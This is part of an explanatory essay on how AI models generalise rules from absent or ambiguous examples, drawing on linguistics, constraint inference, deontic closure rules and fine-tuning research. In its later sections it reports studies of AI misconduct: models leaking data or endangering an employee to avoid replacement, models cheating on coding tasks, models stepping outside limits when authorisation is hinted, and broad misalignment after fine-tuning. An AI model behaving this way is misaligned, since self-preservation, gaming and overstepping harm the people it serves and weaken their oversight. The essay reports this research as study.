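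However, the loss contains terms only for contexts that occur in the data. If a model stored a separate list of scores for each context, training would leave the scores for unseen contexts unchanged. A neural network uses the same internal numbers, or weights, in every context, so training does change its behaviour in unseen contexts, but the loss doesn't directly measure whether that change is good. Almost every long stretch of text is strictly new, so the important question is whether the data contain situations that the network treats similarly.

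A missing action is therefore different from a missing situation. If the transcripts include many folders of duplicates that clerks archived, deletion is a missing action, and training lowers its probability. If no clerk faced a full disk, the situation itself is missing. The assistant's behaviour with a full disk then depends on what carries over from other tasks, much as the logistic regression scored an unseen combination by its parts.

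### Experiments on language models

Grammar is convenient for testing how models generalise, because researchers can remove particular sentences from the training data and see what changes. Children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby", by analogy with "Dad boiled the water". They eventually stop, even though adults rarely correct them systematically. According to a theory called preemption, they learn from hearing "made the baby laugh" in situations where "laughed the baby" would have meant the same thing. According to a rival theory, entrenchment, every ordinary use of "laugh", including "the baby laughed", is evidence against the unseen one.

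In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) trained small language models from scratch on about five million utterances from conversations between children and their carers. For each of six verbs, they prepared two versions of the data. One version left out every sentence that used the verb in a phrase like "made me laugh", and the other left out the same number of other sentences containing the verb. They trained five models on each version, 60 in all, and measured the probability each model assigned to sentences like "Tommy laughed me".

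If "made me laugh" counts against "laughed me", a model trained without "made me laugh" should assign "laughed me" a higher probability. For most of the verbs, the opposite happened, so the supposed negative evidence had acted as positive evidence for the error. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern during training. After a batch containing a sentence like "made me laugh", the probabilities of the correct form and the error tended to rise or fall together, whereas preemption predicts that they move in opposite directions.

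They argue that the models learned that the two forms are similar but not that they compete. Many verbs, such as "boil" and "melt", occur in both, so evidence for one form becomes evidence for the other. This fits how gradient training works. Training on "Tommy made me laugh" never requires the model to predict what follows "Tommy laughed", so it can affect the probability of "me" there only through shared weights, which can raise or lower it.

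The models did learn to avoid the errors. For models trained on the full data, "laughed me" was more surprising than "made me laugh", and the same was true for the other five verbs. The models also showed some preemption at a more general level. Removing the 7,452 sentences like "made me laugh" for all verbs generally made the errors less surprising, though the effect was weak. It mostly remained when the researchers removed these sentences only for verbs like "laugh", not for verbs like "boil". The models seem to have accumulated some negative evidence across many verbs, even though they didn't use it for each verb separately.

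In an earlier 2026 study, Guo, Wu and Yiu reported strong preemption in language models. They measured how much more surprising the error was than the correct form, but Wang and colleagues object that this gap can widen just because the correct form has become more likely. When Wang and colleagues applied the same measure to their own models, three of the six verbs appeared to show preemption for that reason. The objection is a good one, and it would apply to the filing assistant too, because a growing preference for archiving wouldn't by itself show that the assistant had learned to avoid deletion. Wang and colleagues' own result covers only one grammatical pattern and one type of small model. Two of the verbs, "sneeze" and "smile", also switched to showing preemption when the researchers changed how they split the text into tokens and kept endings such as "-ed".

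Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of restrictions in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. The poverty of the stimulus argument holds that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules of grammar, so they must be born with some knowledge of them. The researchers trained models on 10 million to 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech and simple stories. From some versions of the data, they removed the rare sentences that directly support the correct rule over competing rules. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often each model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

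| Restriction | Example of a violation | 10M words, direct evidence removed | 50M words, direct evidence removed | 50M words, direct evidence included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where question words can come from | What did the girl see whether he likes? | 68.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Which verb moves in a question | Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 55.7% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Whom "himself" can refer to | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 52.8% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
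| When "want to" can become "wanna" | Who do you wanna laugh? | 77.7% | 84.9% | 75.2% |

These scores are for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The models learned something about all four restrictions without seeing any sentences marked as violations, but some scores were barely above chance. Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference, so most of what the models learned must have come from related sentences. Children eventually do much better on some of these rules. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children reached 80% on question formation by age five and about 89% on "himself" by six, although those studies used different tasks.

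The high score for "wanna" is less impressive than it looks, because a simple model that considers only the previous four words scored 77.4% on the same test after training on 10 million words. A model can therefore do well by learning which words tend to occur together. The test also shows that a model with little evidence about a word can still have preferences about how it is used, and that those preferences can usually be wrong. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia, where "wanna" hardly ever appears, scored 25.6%, far worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues suspect that these models fell back on associations between question words and verbs.

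Larger models do much better. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored over 90% on every part of the benchmark. Its training text probably includes linguistics papers that label ungrammatical sentences as such, so its score doesn't show how much a model can learn from absence alone.

### Prohibitions revealed by a shortcut not taken

Absence is more informative when the missing action would have helped. If a delivery driver in a hurry always goes the long way round a park, something probably prevents the driver from going through it. Robotics researchers use this idea in constraint inference, where they take an expert's goal as given and work out from the expert's behaviour what was forbidden.

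Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert usually takes good routes but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of a route ξ is proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R(ξ) is its total reward. A prohibition C removes some of the routes, and the remaining ones share the probability. If N independent demonstrations all respect C, their joint probability is

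P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)ᴺ,

where the product runs over the demonstrated routes and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the routes that C leaves open. The rewards of the demonstrated routes are fixed, so the best explanation is the prohibition that makes Z(C) smallest without ruling out anything the expert did. If all routes had the same reward, Z(C) would be proportional to the number of allowed routes, and this would be the size principle again. With unequal rewards, ruling out an attractive route counts for more than ruling out a poor one.

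Suppose a clerk has to free up space on a disk and cares only about time, so each minute spent reduces the reward by one unit. Deleting the duplicates takes one minute, archiving them takes three and copying them to tape takes six. With no prohibition, the method predicts that the clerk will delete them 88% of the time, archive them 12% of the time and almost never use tape. The clerk then archives them three times in a row. The chance of this is about 0.17% if everything is allowed and 86% if deletion is forbidden, so the three examples support a ban on deletion over no ban by about 520 to 1. They support a ban on tape by only 1.02 to 1, because a clerk in a hurry would almost never use tape even if it were allowed.

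The result depends on knowing what the clerk wants. If the clerk also worries about deleting the wrong file, and that worry is equivalent to four extra minutes of work, then deletion counts as five minutes and archiving is the best choice even with no prohibition. The same three examples then favour a ban on deletion by only about 1.4 to 1. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general problem: different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods of this kind therefore usually assume that the rewards are known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data well.

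Scobee and Sastry look for a small set of prohibitions because, if any combination is possible, the one with the highest likelihood forbids everything the expert did not do. Their method adds one simple prohibition at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit too little. On a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, it recovered most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move led away from the goal and the expert would almost never have made it even if it were allowed. From recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method correctly inferred that something was in the way, but it also inferred three prohibitions that didn't exist.

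Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, create negative examples from shortcuts that an expert did not take. Their system learns from safe demonstrations how a robot moves, makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward than the expert did, the system treats it as a violation. They prove that this is correct under ideal conditions, where the expert's behaviour is the best that the rules allow and the alternative, followed by the best allowed continuation, would earn more in total. If that alternative broke no rule, the expert could have followed it and earned more, so the expert's behaviour would not have been the best allowed.

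In four simulated mazes, this method inferred forbidden regions whose overlap with the true ones averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method scored 0.43, although it also had access to data that could include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the earlier one. Zhang and colleagues don't expect their ideal conditions to hold exactly, and the method still needs to be given the reward. If the expert was careless or didn't know of a better route, harmless shortcuts would look forbidden.

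The loss in next-word training has no term for the clerk's goal, but a pretrained model may already predict that a clerk in a hurry will delete duplicates. If a transcript shows the clerk archiving them instead, the gradient lowers the probability of deletion especially sharply. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the gradient for a standard way of learning rewards as the difference between what the expert did and what the current model predicts. The cross-entropy gradient used in next-word training has the same form. However, both approaches need a record of someone facing the choice, and no clerk in the company's transcripts ever had the chance to take a shortcut.

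## Is what was never forbidden allowed?

Suppose the filing company gives its assistant the staff handbook as well as the clerks' transcripts, and the handbook doesn't mention duplicates either. The assistant's closure rule, its default for cases that no stated rule covers, then determines what it does about the full disk and the forty scans. The liberty rule permits whatever is not forbidden, while the residual prohibition rule forbids whatever is not permitted.

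The two rules produce different assistants from the same handbook. Say the handbook allows clerks to open, rename and move files, and forbids them to email files outside the company. An assistant that follows the liberty rule deletes thirty-nine of the forty copies, because nothing forbids it. One that follows the residual prohibition rule keeps all forty, because nothing allows deletion, so the disk stays full. Compressing the scans might free up enough space without losing anything, but the second assistant would refuse to do that too, because the handbook doesn't mention it. The first assistant is more useful until a task involves a harmful act that the handbook's author didn't think to forbid.

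### Weak and strong permission

"Permitted" can mean two things here. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligations and permissions, has a distinction associated with the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm explicitly allows it. In symbols, if O means "it is obligatory that", an act a is weakly permitted when

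¬O¬a,

or in words, when there is no obligation to refrain from a. According to *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), logicians long used this formula for permission in general. It leaves out strong permission, which has to come from a norm of its own.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates the difference with a set of rules that lets people choose whether to have cats but doesn't mention bobcats. Having a cat is strongly permitted, while having a bobcat is only weakly permitted. Standard deontic logic cannot express this difference, so *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) uses a separate symbol for each kind of permission. It also requires the norms to be consistent, so that a strongly permitted act is always weakly permitted too.

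Under the liberty rule, weak permission is enough to act on, while the residual prohibition rule requires strong permission. Anything that was never forbidden is weakly permitted by definition. The company learns very little from this, because it doesn't follow that anyone has approved of the act or would approve if asked.

### Which rule people infer

In *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017), the philosophers Gerald Gaus and Shaun Nichols tested which closure rule people adopt by teaching them a few rules and then asking about an act the rules didn't cover. In the first study, 114 people recruited online learned either prohibitions or permissions. Those who learned prohibitions tended to judge the new act permissible. Those who learned permissions gave answers that didn't differ significantly from chance, and the same happened in a second study with 49 people. The first two studies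 therefore supported only the liberty half of the pattern.

Another of their experiments, with 93 people, found a much clearer contrast between the two kinds of teaching. A group that learned both a permission and a prohibition answered very differently from people who had learned permissions, but only slightly differently from people who had learned prohibitions.

*Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) reports several experiments in which people taught prohibitions inferred that anything not forbidden was allowed (the liberty rule), while people taught permissions inferred that anything not permitted was forbidden (the residual prohibition rule). Those taught both leaned towards the liberty rule. People were less inclined to infer it when the new act could do harm.

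Developmental psychologists later repeated the basic experiment with adults and extended it to obligations and to children. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 120 adults about a farm with four barns, where mice have to follow a rule book. Its only two rules concern the red and yellow barns. Depending on the group, mice may, must not or must visit those barns. The adults then rated from 1 to 6 whether a mouse may visit the green barn. In a simpler version, 103 children aged four to six answered yes or no.

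| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults: visiting the green barn is permissible | Adults: it is forbidden | Adults: it is obligatory | Children who said it was okay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 | 10 of 33 |

The adults' answers to the first two sets of rules are near opposite ends of the scale. This is a large effect for a small change in wording, given that neither set mentions the green barn.

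The result for obligations was less certain. Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults infer liberty from obligations, as long as the mouse also does what it must. The average rating for "forbidden" was significantly below the midpoint of 3.5, but the average rating for "permissible" was not significantly above it. The answers varied about as much as a six-point scale allows, so most people must have chosen a number near one end or the other. They seem to have disagreed about what an obligation implies rather than shared a mild preference for liberty.

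The children mostly said that Marky could not enter the green barn if mice had to enter the other two. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children enforce norms strictly, or that they confuse what one shouldn't do with what one can't do. They add that the adults in their study may have been unusually inclined towards liberty because they came from an individualistic culture.

In the 2023 study, older children were more likely than younger ones to infer that the green barn was allowed when the other two were forbidden. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which studied 115 adults and 120 children in the same age range, found that children who learned prohibitions were restrictive about new acts until the age of five. So even people don't automatically infer that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed.

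### Why the kind of list matters

Gaus and Nichols predicted their results from the theory of pedagogical sampling, which assumes that a teacher knows the rules and chooses what to say so that the learner will work them out. *Closure*, a chapter of Nichols's book *Rational Rules* (2021), applies this theory to a set of prohibitions. When someone teaches a system by listing what is forbidden, the learner has reason to think that anything missing from the list is permitted, because a helpful teacher would have listed it if it were forbidden.

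Some participants explained their answers this way. One wrote that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". Another expected the same but added that "there is no way to know for certain".

A short calculation shows how much the inference depends on the teacher. Suppose the handbook's author lists only prohibitions and mentions each one with probability m. If deleting duplicates is allowed, the author certainly leaves it out. If it is forbidden, the author leaves it out with probability 1 − m. When the handbook doesn't mention deletion, the odds become

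P(allowed | omitted) / P(forbidden | omitted) = P(allowed)/P(forbidden) × 1/(1 − m).

If an author mentions nine in ten prohibitions, an action's absence from the list raises the odds that it is allowed tenfold. If the author mentions only half, the odds double. If the author lists permissions instead, an omission raises the odds that the action is forbidden by a factor of 1/(1 − m), where m is the share of permissions mentioned. Unlike the size principle, this reasoning relies on an author who chooses which rules to state.

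Harm can affect this calculation in two ways. A learner might start with odds of 20 to 1 that a harmful act is forbidden, and the careful author's omission would then only reduce those odds to 2 to 1. The learner might also suspect that the author thought the prohibition too obvious to write down, which lowers m for that act. Either would explain why people were slower to infer that harmful acts were allowed, though the experiments don't show which did.

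It is harder to explain why people who were taught one permission and one prohibition still tended to assume that an unmentioned act was allowed. A teacher who states both kinds of rule is evidently willing to state either, so leaving out a third act gives little evidence about whether it is allowed. Nichols and Gaus describe the tendency as a bias, and it presumably comes from what people already believe about rules in general.

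### When an omission is not a permission

Stegall and colleagues told the participants in the barn experiments that the rule book had only two rules. Most readers of rules, such as staff reading a handbook, get no such assurance. The handbook's author may have written it after a few bad incidents and listed only what had gone wrong, or may have assumed that no clerk would need telling not to delete a client's records. In either case m is low, and the omission is weak evidence of anything.

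Gaus and Nichols mention a cricket match in February 1981 in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made it impossible to hit far enough. The written rules permitted this, but it broke an unwritten rule that everyone knew, which caused such an outcry that the Australian prime minister became involved.

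Sometimes a written rule exists, but the agent cannot see that it applies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines a class of cases in which an AI agent's action breaks an organisation's policy, but the agent's tools return nothing that reveals the relevant facts. For example, the filing assistant might share an employees-only document with a contractor because the restriction is in a separate register that the assistant never opened. Better judgement about closure rules wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the assistant would need access to the register.

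A list can also appear to contain more prohibitions than its first author intended. In experiments in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, people learned that something was a bad idea, such as eating poisonous berries, and passed the lesson down a chain of learners. They increasingly left out the explanation and just said not to do it. By the fourth generation, learners believed that the act was forbidden and that anyone who did it could be punished. A reader who takes every "don't" for a prohibition will misjudge such advice, and may then misjudge what the absence of a "don't" means elsewhere.

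### How formal systems choose a default

Programmers can't rely on a reader's common sense to interpret missing information, so rule-based systems usually have an explicit default. The simplest, the closed-world assumption, comes from databases and treats a statement as false if the database neither contains nor implies it. The open-world assumption treats such a statement as unknown. A local closed-world assumption treats only certain kinds of record as complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a software service that has passed its tests but needs approval before deployment, and whose record doesn't mention approval. If the list of approvals is complete, the service hasn't been approved, but if the list is incomplete, someone has to ask.

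The closed-world assumption gives the residual prohibition rule when applied to a complete list of permitted acts, but the liberty rule when applied to a complete list of forbidden acts, so it isn't cautious in itself.

In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) let a system's designer choose whether each kind of act is permitted or forbidden by default. Under permissive closure, the system treats an act as permissible unless it can prove the act impermissible, which they consider reasonable for simple acts like walking or sitting. Under prohibitive closure, it treats an act as impermissible unless it can prove the act permissible, which they consider reasonable for sensitive acts like sharing personal information.

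Their system must also handle people changing their minds. Suppose a woman called Karli lets the system tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. Under prohibitive closure, this creates one exception, and everything else in her medical records stays private. If she later says not to share her medical records at all, the broader and more recent ban cancels the exception. But if she allows the system to share her records and forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the narrower ban holds whichever she said first. When a permission and a ban overlap only partly, the ban applies where they overlap.

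Olson and colleagues built these rules into SocialBot, a program that answers questions about what its users like, and tested it on 1,536 artificial conversations covering every combination of conflicting instructions they had identified. It responded correctly in all of them. But the test involved only one kind of act, sharing preferences, and SocialBot's designers had written the rules and decided in advance that this act calls for prohibitive closure. A company would also have to decide whether deletion calls for prohibitive closure, and the case for it is strong because a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

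The form of a rule can also set a default without anyone noticing. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that turns written policies into automatic checks on an AI agent's actions. Some checks block an action while a condition holds, and others block it until a condition holds. A company could write its rule about client records either way: "block deletion if the file is a client record" or "block deletion until someone has confirmed that the file is not a client record". Both checks give the same result when it is known whether the file is a client record. If the file has no label, the first check allows the deletion and the second blocks it. NOMOS therefore prefers the second form for policies that require confirmation or authorisation.

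Gaus and Nichols argue that liberty is a good general default for open, changing societies, because people constantly meet new circumstances and can explore them without first establishing that they are allowed to. They also discuss critics, such as the philosopher Rainer Forst, who object that a presumption of liberty itself needs justifying and tilts morality away from values like equality. Even if Gaus and Nichols are right about societies, their argument is weaker for an assistant with access to a company's files, because the company would bear the consequences of the assistant's exploration, and some mistakes would be permanent.

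### Do language models follow the same pattern?

No published experiment seems to have trained one copy of a language model only on prohibitions and another only on permissions, then compared how they treat an act that neither set mentions. The idea that the human pattern carries over to trained models is therefore a hypothesis.

The closest test concerns rules in a model's prompt. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 short scenarios like the one about the unapproved service and gave six models three versions of each. The versions had the same facts but different instructions about how to treat missing information. In 192 of the scenarios, the correct answer depends on the instruction. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, got all three versions right in 99% of these, but Llama 4 Scout, also from Meta, did so in only 18%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 77%, although it answered 94% of all the questions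 correctly. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a fixed strategy could score 90% without getting all three versions right in any of the 192 scenarios.

The models' mistakes were mostly failures to treat a missing fact as false when they should have. When the instructions said the relevant records were complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 treated a missing fact as false only 50% to 62% of the time and otherwise answered "unknown". They never treated one as false when the instructions said the records were incomplete. When the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, these three asked for more information in 21% to 23% of the cases they should have denied.

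We can infer little about the liberty rule from this apparent caution, because a missing fact in this benchmark can count as false or unknown but never as grounds for approval. The models also had a stated closure rule to follow, whereas the filing assistant has to supply its own.

*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) addresses permission more directly. It compares how models behave when features of a situation change, including whether the model appears to have authorisation to step outside its limits. Explicit authorisation made the models more likely to go out of bounds in every scenario, while implied authorisation did so only in some, apparently those that made the alternative rule seem acceptable. The experiment doesn't show what the models would do with no hint of authorisation.

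There is reason to expect a model that reads a list of rules to follow something like the human pattern, because its pretraining text was written by people who make these inferences and expect their readers to make them. A model that predicts such text well should pick up some of them. Fine-tuning is different because nothing in the procedure represents a teacher who chose what to include. A model fine-tuned on a thousand prohibitions might learn that all other acts are allowed, or it might just learn to refuse more often.

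The fine-tuning evidence so far suggests that models do not follow the human pattern. People who learned only what was allowed concluded that other things were forbidden, but many of the models that Cao and colleagues and Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless tasks became more likely to carry out harmful ones. The comparison is loose, because a demonstration is not a statement that something is permitted, and the models had already learned to refuse some requests before this training. Still, if the models had treated their examples as a complete list of permitted acts, they should have refused more requests.

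The human results don't clearly predict what the filing assistant will do. The clerks' transcripts resemble a list of permissions, which would favour leaving the duplicates alone. But the assistant's earlier training probably included many refusals of dangerous requests, which resemble prohibitions, and people who learned both kinds of rule tended to assume that whatever wasn't forbidden was allowed. Deleting files can do harm, which would weaken that tendency by an unknown amount.

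Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by training copies of one model on invented office rules, with only permissions for some copies and only prohibitions for others. Some copies would also learn that their list of rules was complete, and others that it wasn't. Researchers would then give all of them the full disk and the forty scans. If the models reason as people do about a teacher, being told whether the list is complete should change how many of them delete the files. If it makes no difference, their behaviour more likely depends on how often the training text contained words like "must not".

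## What fills the gap when the examples fit several rules

When two rules give the clerks' transcripts the same probability, the transcripts cannot change the odds between them, so the learner's prior determines which rule it favours. Suppose its prior favours "delete whenever it helps" over "delete only when asked" by 3 to 1. If no transcript contains a request to delete or a task where deleting would have helped, the learner will still favour the first rule by 3 to 1 after ten thousand transcripts.

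In a language model, the prior lies in the weights that earlier training produced. Fine-tuning adjusts them in small steps, so it tends to find a solution near its starting point. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, use a simple regression to show how this can settle a tie. Suppose every example combines a type of task with a particular user's name, and every response shows the same odd trait, such as old-fashioned language. The trait could belong to the task, to the name or partly to each. If t is the weight on the task and u the weight on the name, the regression fits n examples by minimising

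n(1 − t − u)² + a·t² + c·u².

The first term is the error on the examples, which is zero whenever t and u add up to 1. The other two terms penalise moves away from the original model, and they alone determine how the weight is divided between t and u. At the minimum, a·t = c·u. Clarke and colleagues assume that a name is a much fainter signal than a type of task, which makes its penalty larger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the task gets 30 times as much weight as the name, and more examples of the same kind do not change that ratio. They offer this only as a simplified hypothesis about what happens in a real network.

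### Where a language model's prior comes from

Most of a language model's prior comes from pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of a model, saved at different points in pretraining, were fine-tuned on the same examples of insecure code. Some copies became more likely to choose harmful answers to other questions, while others became slightly safer. Since the examples were identical, the difference must come from the weights that pretraining had produced. Anthropic similarly found that its Claude models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining where their safety data had gaps.

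Pretraining text includes many authors and fictional speakers, and a pretrained model can continue a text in the manner of any of them. Developers then train it to answer as one character, usually a polite and helpful assistant. That character becomes part of the prior too, but enough evidence can outweigh it. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The change followed an S-shaped curve, which fits a model of belief updating in which evidence builds up until it outweighs the learner's earlier belief.

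Training also favours solutions that are easy to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) cites experiments by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which models learned a general tendency to give harmful answers more easily than a tendency to give them only on the topic of their training data.

### Changing the prior while keeping the examples

If a model's prior decides which rule it learns when the examples fit several, a developer should be able to change what the model learns without changing the examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

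In their simplest experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote chat transcripts in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they like American things, or just because of taste. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same transcripts.

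The models learned different values. The one trained on documents about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items in areas the transcripts never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested models trained on the documents and then on general instructions instead of cheese preferences. These models showed the values less strongly, so the cheese transcripts contributed to the effect, but they couldn't have determined which value each model learned.

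This is the clearest demonstration that a prior can decide between rules that fit the same data. It is also a very favourable case, because the documents named the value and connected it to the cheese. Ordinary pretraining text is unlikely to explain a particular company's filing habits so directly.

A more realistic test put a model in charge of a company's email. The model discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations of one request and one response, none of them resembling this situation. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why "the ends justify the means" is poor reasoning for a system with limited knowledge. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Li, Wichers and colleagues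 measured how often two models from Alibaba's Qwen family took the harmful option.

| Additional training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. The combination also did better than conversations with written reasoning, even when the conversations in the combination had no written reasoning.

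For these tests, the researchers started from finished chat models, not base models. In the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one commenter worried that a model that already has an identity might treat such documents as a description of how its developers want it to appear, and pretend to fit it. One of the researchers replied that they normally use base models, which have no such identity yet, and had used chat models here to see whether the method would help models already in production. The researcher conceded that a capable model might later infer that some of the documents were synthetic.

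The advantage shrinks as fine-tuning increases. Li, Wichers and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and increased the example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a similar result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning, but only 10 times fewer when they did. With 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and both versions were close to zero. The test was then too easy to tell them apart, and this comparison used only one training run per setting. Developers who already do a lot of reasoning training may therefore gain little from the extra stage.

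Li, Wichers and colleagues used the same method to compare three versions of a spec, all containing the same five rules. The first stated the rules without explanation, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into many detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules.

The explanations had a clear advantage in reducing how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases when trained on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The figures for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and 0%. An assistant that knows only "never delete client records" could decide that a duplicate scan isn't a record. That would be harder if it had also learned that the company can't reconstruct what it loses and wants a person to make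 that decision.

### From insecure code to general malice

In the cheese experiment, the researchers wrote down the broad value they wanted each model to learn. Models have also learned broad rules from narrow examples when nobody wrote the rule down. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the team called emergent misalignment. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

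Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and added controls. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

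Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned and no set of correct answers did, so the cause was the wrong answers, not the topics or the fine-tuning itself. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because the obvious ones also taught the model to give absurd answers, which the graders didn't count as misaligned. A version of GPT-4o with no safety training became misaligned to a similar degree.

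Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. For health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were wrong, but for code it took three-quarters. Just 35 further training steps on secure code were enough to reduce the share of misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though health was unrelated to the original problem.

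Later work confirmed that the effect is general. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three model families, including in models with only half a billion parameters. Its cleaner datasets also raised the share of coherent answers from 67% to 99%. Wang and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter model from this work that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. In a more ordinary case, models that learned to cheat on coding problems in OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments became more deceptive, though not broadly malicious.

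Follow-ups in 2026 also showed how much the effect depends on circumstances. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Part of the misalignment measured in these studies may therefore come from the loss of earlier safety training rather than from anything the model learned from bad answers. Cao and colleagues also observed this loss after fine-tuning on harmless data.

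### A persona from old bird names

Betley and colleagues later showed that the examples don't have to be bad. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on requests for the name of a bird, each answered with one of 208 now-obsolete American bird names from a book published in 1838. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on topics unrelated to birds. Betley and colleagues called this kind of result weird generalization. A person who gave only old bird names might be a historian or a collector of old books, but the model generalised to the broader explanation that the speaker belongs to the period.

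The names fit at least two rules, "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the nineteenth century would". Which one a model learns seems to depend on the model. Clarke and colleagues note that the original work found a much weaker effect in models with public weights, and they found the same in their own tests. After training on 600 examples with old names, Qwen3-8B answered in a nineteenth-century style only 8.1% of the time.

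People are not good at predicting these effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automatic search for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour elsewhere, and found 6,575 of them. They showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets of varying difficulty and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, so the data contained clues that the researchers mostly missed.

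The search looked for unusual cases, so the number it found doesn't show how common they are in practice. But at least one has reached a deployed product. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills that turned out to make it more dishonest, and that the discovery led to changes in the training of Opus 4.8.

### Is the broad rule just simpler?

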